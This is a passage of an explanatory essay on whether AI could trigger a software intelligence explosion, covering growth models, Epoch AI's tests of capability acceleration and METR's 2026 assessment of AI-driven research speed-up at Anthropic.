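In the middle case, Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds raises the threshold for r from 1 to 3, well above the top of Chan and colleagues' reported interval. In the last case, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

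When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on the effective amount of research, however many researchers there are. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which σ is about 0.83 and even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. If compute and labour have equal weight, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which gives 32. A thousand times as many researchers would speed up progress about tenfold, and a million times as many about 24-fold.

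The ceiling is very sensitive to σ, rising from about 6 at σ = 0.71 to about 1,000 at σ = 0.91. Measuring an elasticity to within 0.1 would be a good result in economics, but it would not be precise enough to determine whether compute limits the speedup to six times or a thousand.

A ceiling rules out a singularity but still allows a burst of progress. Suppose software efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months, and automation then multiplies the research workforce by 1,000, with σ = 0.83, λ = 1 and β = 0.72. By a rough calculation, progress jumps to ten times its old pace, then slows as ideas get harder to find, falling to about three times the old pace by the time software is ten times as efficient. That tenfold gain takes about three months instead of fifteen.

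### Four laboratories and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If the laboratories responded by using much more compute per employee, compute and staff are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices, using 27 yearly observations, although the years they list for the four laboratories add up to 25.

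They first used raw compute as the input and estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that research labor could easily substitute for compute. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

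The difference is too large to be sampling noise. A unit of compute became much cheaper, but the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Whichever way compute is measured, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on it. Measured in raw units, they seem to have been shifting towards an input that had become cheaper, but measured in large experiments, they were spending more on one that had become more expensive, which firms do when they can't manage without it.

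Neither version is convincing. Whitfill and Wu say that adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This counts against the first version, although they consider its data relatively better.

The second version depends heavily on a single news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year, so the number of large experiments never changes in their data. The ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why it accounts for 98% of the variation. With training compute held constant, the estimate of σ depends only on whether staff numbers moved with relative prices. The staff numbers also include employees who do no research.

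These data also come from a period, 2014 to 2024, when laboratories moved towards more compute per researcher. Full automation in a software explosion would suddenly leave each researcher with far less, so an elasticity measured over that period may no longer hold.

### Rounds of improvement take time

In August 2026, Ord argued that these models make a singularity look easier to reach than it is. One reason is that they assume a power law, which excludes cases such as dA/dt = A log A, where growth is superexponential but A never reaches infinity in finite time. Such growth could happen if researchers learned from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number. Ord admits that this case is narrow, since a little duplication of work or a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would slow growth below this rate.

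His stronger argument is that the equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI systems have to design, train and test a successor before it can start work on the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the *generation time*. Suppose every round takes one month and adds A² to A. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A starts at 1 and reaches infinity after one month. With monthly rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five months. A still grows extraordinarily fast but stays finite, for the same reason that fixed time steps remove the singularity from Bellina and colleagues' models.

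A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that it occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

- The lengths of the rounds have a finite sum.
- The gains from the rounds add up to infinity.

A singularity can occur even if the gain per round is small. If each round takes half as long as the one before, adding 1 to A every round is enough. But if the nth round takes 1/n months, no gain per round is large enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months, the total time is finite (about 101 months), and there is a singularity even when the gain per round shrinks as 1/n.

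In the example with monthly rounds, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a month. A forecaster who saw only the doubling times might expect a singularity, as in the AI 2027 curve. To know whether one was possible, they would also need to know whether the rounds were getting shorter.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. AI can redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, but these improvements probably run out quickly if the model stays the same. He expects growth to be superexponential while AI shortens generation times, to become a very fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally to level off.

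The growth of A alone may not show until late whether a singularity is coming. Suppose the first round takes 4.5 months, and each round doubles A and takes 25% less time than the one before. The singularity comes at 18 months. Now suppose that no round can take less than half a month. The first eight rounds, which last about 16 months and make A 256 times as large, are the same. After that, A doubles every half-month and there is no singularity.

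### A fixed delay removes the singularity

Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a continuous model. In it, better software adds to the AI workforce only after a fixed deployment delay D:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β)·(kA(t − D))^λ.

During any period of length D, the size of the workforce depends only on earlier values of A, which were finite. A can therefore rise by only a finite amount in that period, and the same applies to the next, so A never reaches infinity, however large r is.

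Growth is still superexponential if r is above 1, because the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r in every period of length D. With a delay of three months and r = 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Once A reaches 1,000, it takes about six months to reach a million and about six more to reach a trillion. So r = 1 is still the threshold for accelerating growth, but exceeding it no longer makes A infinite in finite time.

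The proof assumes that all feedback passes through the delay, so it doesn't cover a system that can also improve itself instantly, or one that keeps shortening the delay. Ord's conditions cover shrinking delays, and they allow a singularity only if the delays shrink towards zero fast enough.

### Fast growth on both sides of the threshold

Whether the curve would eventually reach infinity matters little for most practical purposes. In Chan and colleagues' model, the tenfold speedup comes before the singularity, so removing the singularity need not remove the speedup. In the example with a minimum round of half a month, A still grows about 17-million-fold a year. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an explosion but argues that AI is improving so rapidly that it will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects, with or without a singularity.

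Growth can also be very fast when r is below 1. GovAI notes that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Take λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, so that r is about 0.7, and suppose automation multiplies research effort by 1,000. If compute is not a bottleneck, progress jumps to 32 times its old pace, then slows to eight times that pace by the time software is a thousand times as efficient. This thousandfold gain takes about three months, compared with almost four years at the earlier doubling time of 4.5 months.

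A model with r slightly above 1 and no initial jump would be far slower over the same range. The size of the initial jump, the room left for improvement and the supply of compute can therefore matter more than whether r is above or below 1.

Companies' choices can also move the threshold. In Li and colleagues' model, diverting a constant share of AI workers from improving AI delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. With λ = 1.40, diverting half of them makes the wait about 2.6 times as long. Diverting a share that rises with A can prevent the singularity. With Chan and colleagues' central values, growth becomes exponential if companies divert 47% of the AI workforce when A is ten times today's level and 85% when it is a thousand times today's level.

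Even a singularity in efficiency might leave AI weak at some kinds of work. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. With unlimited computing power, current methods might still fail on tasks whose results can't be scored cleanly.

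## Epoch AI's test of eight curves on four capability measures

Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check may also explain a change that has already happened. Several measures of AI ability began to rise faster in 2024, around the time laboratories started training reasoning models in this way. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI examined this speed-up by asking which of eight curves best predicts the scores of later models. It used four measures:

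- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a score for GPT-3.5 added so that the series starts in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index that combines several sets of competition and research-level problems;
- an index of results on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind ECI. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, one fit can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The mathematics and WeirdML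 indices apply much the same formula to individual questions.

### The eight candidates

In the table, y is the score on one of the four measures and t is the time in years since the first model in the series.

| Curve | Formula | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new slope |
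| Broken line | a line that bends once if BIC favours it | A new slope from a date found by searching |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Gains that grow by a constant percentage |
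| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at t₀ |

For the time horizon, a straight line means exponential growth in hours, and the exponential curve means double exponential growth.

Epoch constrained the smooth curves so that none could level off, so the study compares steady progress with acceleration. Only the reasoning split and the broken line could have shown a slowdown.

### Forecasting from an expanding window

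In the first round for ECI, Epoch fits the eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and measures each curve's root-mean-square error on models released in the following six months. It then repeats the test, adding one model at a time to the data used for fitting, and averages each curve's errors over all rounds.

The first cutoff is January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, so that each curve is first fitted to at least four or five points. Epoch also measured errors on the next model alone and over three, nine and twelve months. The six-month criterion is a compromise between forecasting a useful distance ahead and having enough later data to check the forecasts.

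In the early rounds, one model scored well above the linear trend. By a rough calculation from Epoch's published scores, a straight line through GPT-3.5 and the record-setting models up to June 2024 gives about 131 for mid-December 2024. OpenAI's o1, released that month, scored 142. Errors this large weigh heavily in the average, so a curve that was already bending upwards has an advantage even if the explanation behind its bend is wrong.

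The reasoning split has its own advantage because Epoch chose it already knowing the later scores. Cross-validation withholds those scores only when fitting the lines. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have proposed the split, which requires at least two reasoning models to fit a second line and the knowledge that reasoning models warrant a separate one.

Epoch repeated the test with four ways of selecting the data, because the choice of models can change the trend:

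- only models that beat every earlier one on release;
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record;
- the best score available on each day, which stays flat between records;
- the same daily series with a sloping line between records.

In the third version, more frequent releases can look like faster progress even if the models improve at the same pace. The last version addresses this problem. For the first two versions, Epoch calculated errors both per model and per day, so that a month with many releases would not dominate.

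To check how robust each ranking was, Epoch removed one model at a time, or one continuous tenth of a daily series, and ranked the curves again. Epoch included any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials in the set of best performers, so with 20 or fewer models, beating it once was enough. Epoch describes this as an approximate check rather than a formal test.

### Three measures sped up and one did not

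ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the reasoning split did best across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The broad conclusions held for all four ways of selecting the data. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. A quadratic and a pair of straight lines can forecast six months ahead about equally well but disagree widely about 2030. Rival fits to the time horizon alone also disagree widely about that year.

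The three measures are also not fully independent. Ho and colleagues found that an earlier version of ECI predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, and ECI includes FrontierMath, one of the sources for the mathematics index. *METR Time Horizons* uses ECI to check the time-horizon speed-up, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that a shared measurement flaw could produce both accelerations. For example, developers often design benchmarks with current models in mind, so the scale may stretch as models change.

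On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on working under these limits. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's author, converts WeirdML scores into human working time and finds that this time horizon doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. The horizon more than tripled in three months, from 1.9 hours for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.2 hours for o1-preview. The next sixfold increase took 17 months, a doubling time of about six and a half months, compared with a little over five in the year before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On these few points, WeirdML performance seems to have jumped without growing faster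 afterward.

### What the reasoning explanation adds

Naming a cause makes it possible to compare models that have it with models released at the same time that don't. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model, came out three days apart in February 2025. In the data for Epoch AI's September 2026 update, they score 141.8 and 137.6. Release date can't explain that gap, although differences between the two companies could. Leading reasoning and non-reasoning models overlapped for less than six months, which is too short to compare their slopes. For simplicity, the update counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so from then on the category depends only on release date.

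Epoch also warns that the label covers several changes. Within a few months, companies began using more computing power to answer each question, did more reinforcement learning after initial training, and had models write out their reasoning. Testing the same model with written reasoning on and off would isolate the effect of that reasoning, but not the effect of the new training.

Different causes of the acceleration imply different futures. Popst argues in a forum comment that the acceleration may be temporary, because laboratories were expanding expensive new methods from a very low base, and spending on them can't keep growing so quickly once it is a large share of the total. Popst also points out that ECI sped up at least 18 months before AI could have helped researchers much with their coding, so the 2024 turn is poor evidence for a self-improvement loop. No slowdown had appeared by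 June 2026. In the September update, the scores of record-setting reasoning models rise by 14 points a year and stay within about two points of a straight line, which is also mild evidence against the curves in which progress keeps accelerating.

The explanation also implies that progress should have sped up most where answers are easy to check. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where this is the case, so Epoch cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. But a program also scores WeirdML, the fourth measure, so easy checking can't be the whole explanation.

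### Searching for the date of a break

Epoch had earlier looked for the turn without dividing models by type, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. It took 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025, tried 5,000 dates for a bend in the line, and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

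Almost any noisy series looks bent somewhere, and a search finds the place where it looks most bent. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, explains why the ordinary significance test fails here: if there was no break, its date has no meaning, so the usual theory doesn't apply. The right comparison is with the largest test statistic that chance would produce over all the dates tried. Andrews (2003), in a correction to that article, gives more accurate critical values, based on 100,000 simulations. For a break in one parameter they are:

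| Dates considered | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time | Exceeded by chance 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One date, fixed in advance | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| Any date in the middle 70% of the series | 8.7 | 12.2 |
| Any date in the middle 80% | 9.1 | 12.6 |

Epoch searched the middle 80% of the series for a breakpoint and found one at 8 April 2024. The AIC was 48.8 for the straight line and 43.6 for the broken one. AIC adds a penalty of 4 for the broken line's two extra parameters, so the test statistic is 5.2 + 4, or about 9.2. If Epoch had chosen that date in advance, chance would produce a value that high in only about one in 400 series. Because Epoch searched for the date, the probability is about one in 20.

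Andrews' values are only a rough guide here. They assume explanatory variables without a trend, but Epoch's explanatory variable is time itself. Epoch's two segments also have to meet, so moving the bend by a few weeks hardly changes the fit, and the search has fewer separate chances to find a false break than the table assumes. However, Epoch's small sample of 17 points makes a false break more likely than the table assumes. Hansen's lectures *Structural Breaks* (2012) give an example with about 50 years of quarterly American GDP, in which a break found by searching has a p-value of 0.008 by Andrews' method, but 0.106 when he simulates the test on series without a break.

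Ho and colleagues tested how often a breakpoint search finds a false acceleration in AI benchmark scores. They simulated scores with no acceleration, searched for the best breakpoint, and counted an acceleration whenever the slope after it was sufficiently steeper than the slope before. The false positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the series. In real data, they found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep, just short of the factor of two they required.

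Epoch checked its result by drawing 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models. The broken line had the better AIC in 90% of them. This shows the bend doesn't depend on one or two points. But resampling a series that bends by chance usually gives another series that bends, so the check can't show how often a straight trend would have produced the same pattern.

The resamples put the break between March 2023 and August 2024, with 90% confidence. That range ends just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, but a break date of April 2024, found by search, is still compatible with those models causing a jump in September. A broken line whose segments must meet can't represent a jump, so it has to start climbing before the jump. If we extend the two lines in Epoch's September 2026 update backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before the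 first reasoning model.

### The year GPT-4 stayed on top

The size of the speed-up depends heavily on GPT-4. It led ECI for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and no later model has led for much more than three months. A line that starts from such an unusually strong model will be too flat. In the September update, non-reasoning models improve by 6.4 points a year. Without GPT-4, the other nine improve by almost 11, and reasoning models improve only about 1.3 times as fast, instead of 2.2 times. The jump in September 2024 is just under five points either way. The drawback of leaving GPT-4 out is that the remaining models cover only one year.

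In the longer series from Epoch's earlier analysis, progress before 2024 appears uneven rather than slow. From Google's GLaM in December 2021 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the best score rose by 17 points, or about 13 a year, nearly as fast as after the break. Over the next 11 months it rose by less than one point. By these figures, the acceleration in 2024 was partly a return to an earlier pace after a pause. But Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Its interval for GLaM runs from 89 to 116, and if the true score was at the top, the early rate was only about 8 points a year.

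## A step or a faster slope at Anthropic in 2026

One unusually strong model can distort a trend line, as GPT-4 did, and only later models show whether the trend has changed. Forecasters faced this problem again when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, which uses internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's graph to put Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining between 15 and 16 points a year, so an eight-point gain would normally have taken about six months instead of two.

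If this was a one-off step, later models should lie on a line parallel to the old one but higher. If the slope changed, later models should rise further and further above the old line. The Mythos Preview result might also have been lucky, in which case its successors should fall back to the old line. All three explanations fit the April score, but their predictions differ more with each month.

Anthropic calculated the new slope for two possible break dates. With the break at Opus 4.5, in November 2025, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Moving the break by one model more than doubles the new slope, because the steeper slope depends almost entirely on the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That gap is uncertain, and eight points in two months is a rate of 48 points a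 year, which is lower than the calculated 67.4.

### How large was the jump?

The research group AI Impacts compares jumps in different technologies by extending the earlier trend to the date of the jump and calculating how many more years the trend would have needed to reach the new level. In a study of 38 trends, reported in 2020, it found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once. It picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so such events are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

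On the AECI, two months at the old rate would have added 2.6 points. Mythos Preview added about eight, which put it about four months ahead of trend. That is negligible by AI Impacts' standard, but the standard measures jumps in years of progress, which makes it hard to meet in a field that moves this fast. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase, which no single model could plausibly bring.

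The size of the jump also depends on which ability is measured. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence on hacking, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. It was unclear whether the model was much better at finding them in practice.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd named METR's 80% time horizon as a result to watch and expected about six hours if the jump was real. METR estimated four hours, which is still a large gain over Opus 4.6's 70 minutes. The horizon doubled 1.8 times in two months, which would take about seven months at the usual pace.

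Todd considered four explanations:

- Mythos Preview was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind on Epoch's index.
- Anthropic increased training compute by an unusually large amount and can't keep doing so. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a model about five times larger.
- AI had learned general skills for long tasks, so progress on such tasks would go on accelerating.
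- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could now progress three times as fast.

He found the first two most plausible. Outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's index, which covers the best models from every company, not only Anthropic's. One of Todd's readers pointed out that these estimates were converted from Anthropic's own scores, so they aren't a separate measurement, but they are consistent with Anthropic catching up. Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterwards, was back on Anthropic's earlier trend, as one would expect if Mythos Preview's gain came from its size.

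### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR saw data that other forecasters lacked. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of the data, which includes headcount, training compute, code output, staff surveys, scores for unreleased models and records of algorithmic efficiency.

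METR had considered a marked speed-up unlikely, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute. After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project changed their minds, although they still disagreed among themselves. They reached these conclusions:

- Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
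- Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.
- Faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.
- AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.
- No bottleneck seemed likely to stop further progress within twelve months. METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

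The range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the statistical interval because the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the lowest would mean there was hardly any acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions match his own.

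The AECI result therefore has much stronger public evidence behind it than the 80% estimate, which readers have to take largely on trust. METR changed its mind against its own expectations, which counts in its favour, but it says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the report gives a favoured explanation for the speed-up, but it is published only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

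### What the unreleased models added

METR's graph includes three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their code names and when their training ended: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. These models provide later data for testing the readings of April's scores. The table extends each reading to 1 October 2026.

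| Reading of Mythos Preview | AECI score predicted for October |
|---|---|
| Lucky result, old line continues | 163 |
| One-off step, old slope continues | 169 |
| Slope of 28.8 since Opus 4.5 | 172 to 175 |
| Slope of 67.4 since Opus 4.6 | 194 to 197 |

The last two rows give ranges because the line can start from either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. Model 4 scored 178.6, according to the Chinese-language article *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (新智元, 2026). The doubled slope gave the closest estimate, and the step's estimate was almost ten points too low.

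Forecasting AI Futures read the April scores off a graph, and Anthropic may have adjusted the index since, so a gap of two or three points would mean little. Dating Model 4 by the end of its training instead of its release could also make progress look faster. But even if Model 4 had come out two months later, the step reading would have predicted only 171.

Thezvi argues that from the public models alone, one could still have made a case for a step at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. The public models' rough scores in the table, 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, already weakened that case, and the unreleased models made it much weaker.

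The estimates also changed in the opposite direction from what a step would produce. If Anthropic had gained about five extra points in April 2026 and otherwise kept its old slope, a line fitted to the year from October 2025 would be roughly 1.5 times as steep as the old one, and adding later models would bring that ratio down towards 1. Instead, the ratio rose. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models.

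A step together with a smaller change of slope remains possible. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and finds that a slope 1.63 times the old one then fits the scores quite well. Assuming a jump there is reasonable because Mythos is a larger class of model than Opus, and adding a larger class gives a company a one-time gain.

dprkay also points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher. They may be versions of the same underlying models, in which case they add less independent evidence than their number suggests. The Opus models taken alone have risen even faster than the Mythos models, by almost 35 points a year against 27 to 29. That can't continue for long without Opus overtaking Mythos. dprkay suspects that Anthropic has been using Mythos to train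 Opus, which would be another temporary gain.

### Was Anthropic's earlier progress too slow?

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, and gives an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 as one reason. If Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 had been 20 points a year instead of about 15.5, the recent slope of 29 would be 1.45 times the old one. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated a ratio of 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that this differs from the Anthropic-only estimate because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

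In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist gives a simpler explanation, that Anthropic got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. On this view, the industry's acceleration in 2024, which Epoch AI described best with separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. The slope for Anthropic's models didn't change in this way until late 2025, when it roughly doubled, as OpenAI's had. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and the industry isn't moving at four times its original pace.

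80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports the argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the faster trend that began with reasoning models in 2024 was still nearly straight in mid-2026. A change in training methods can evidently keep a slope steep for more than a year.

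Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would be a better test, because OpenAI's researchers also use capable coding agents. If AI assistance doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should by now show a second acceleration after the one in 2024. If the cause was reinforcement learning arriving late at Anthropic, Anthropic should settle into a steady new slope and OpenAI should show no second acceleration.

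### What staff say and what they produce

The 80% estimate implies that AI makes Anthropic's researchers much more productive, and the researchers agree. In February 2026, their median estimate of the gain from Opus 4.6 was twofold. For Mythos Preview, the average estimate was fourfold. By October, users of the best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI.

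METR treats the October figure as very weak evidence. It came from informal polls on Slack that people answered with little effort, and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. When METR (2026) introduced its own survey, it warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

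Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one sense of a fourfold productivity gain, in which Anthropic would be equally well off if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

Code output gives a less subjective estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated what the increase would mean for research output if the new code were as good as the old. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, research output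 is then proportional to the square root of code output, so eight times the code would yield 2.83 times the research.

Kwa's result hardly changes if other work is a poor substitute for code. Extra code is then worth little, so researchers would have produced eight times as much only if coding had become much faster, by a factor of about 23 in one of his examples. That would have freed a lot of time for other work, and the overall gain would still be 2.75 times. The quality of the code matters more. If AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough figure Kwa takes from the METR experiment, the overall gain falls to about 2 times. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

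Because AI progress also needs compute, Kwa uses a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that it rises only with the 0.55 power of researchers' productivity. Applying both formulas to Anthropic's code output gives:

| Quarter | Code per person | Researcher productivity | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
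| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

These figures are consistent with METR's account. In late 2025, when the slope changed, AI explained only about a third of the acceleration, so something else must have contributed. By the spring of 2026, AI could explain most of the acceleration. The agreement is loose, because the exponents are educated guesses and METR already had Anthropic's code figures when it made its estimate. The October polls don't fit, because a twelvefold gain in productivity would make progress almost four times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range.

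### Which tasks doubled

METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and the AECI consists largely of tasks whose results are easy to verify. This narrow coverage affects the size of the acceleration only if progress on other work has sped up less. In OpenAI's figures for its own research requests, the 80% horizon barely moved between March and October, which suggests that progress on other work may have sped up less. However, METR found signs that the AECI has at times understated the growth of AI's real-world effects.

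### A doubled slope and a threshold

Anthropic has its own threshold, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It planned specific precautions for that point, such as better protection against theft of its models. In August it said it had not reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration overall.

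METR's central estimates make this a close call. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic uses this line to decide when to take precautions. Passing a factor of two doesn't change the process itself, whereas passing r = 1 does in the simplest model of a software explosion. METR's study doesn't measure r.

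The study supports a feedback loop of some strength, since Anthropic's models help build their successors and progress has become faster. But a feedback loop should make the slope keep rising as AI does more of the work, while a new training method could raise it just once. AECI scores can't yet distinguish the two. If the pace rose evenly from 1.3 times the old rate in October 2025 to 2.5 times a year later, the scores would stay within about two points of those produced by a constant pace of 1.9 times, the average over that year. If both patterns were extended, their scores would be about seven points apart by April 2027.

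dprkay's own guess lies between them, with a pace of about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and a more recent rise to about two. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would amount to superexponential growth in time horizons.

McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed in the coming weeks. The analysis would be most useful if it separated AI's contribution from other causes in each quarter, because we would expect a growing contribution from a feedback loop but not from a late gain from reinforcement learning.

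## How much data it takes to tell a threshold from steady growth

A year of Anthropic's scores couldn't show whether its pace was still rising or had settled at a higher level. In October 2026, Li and colleagues calculated how much data it takes to answer such a question, for an observer with far better data than anyone has about a real laboratory.

### Counting improvements

The observer knows exactly when each improvement to AI software arrives. Improvements arrive at random, like the clicks of a Geiger counter. Their average rate either stays constant (r = 1) or rises by a fixed percentage with each improvement (r > 1). After a preset number of improvements, the observer must decide which is happening, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

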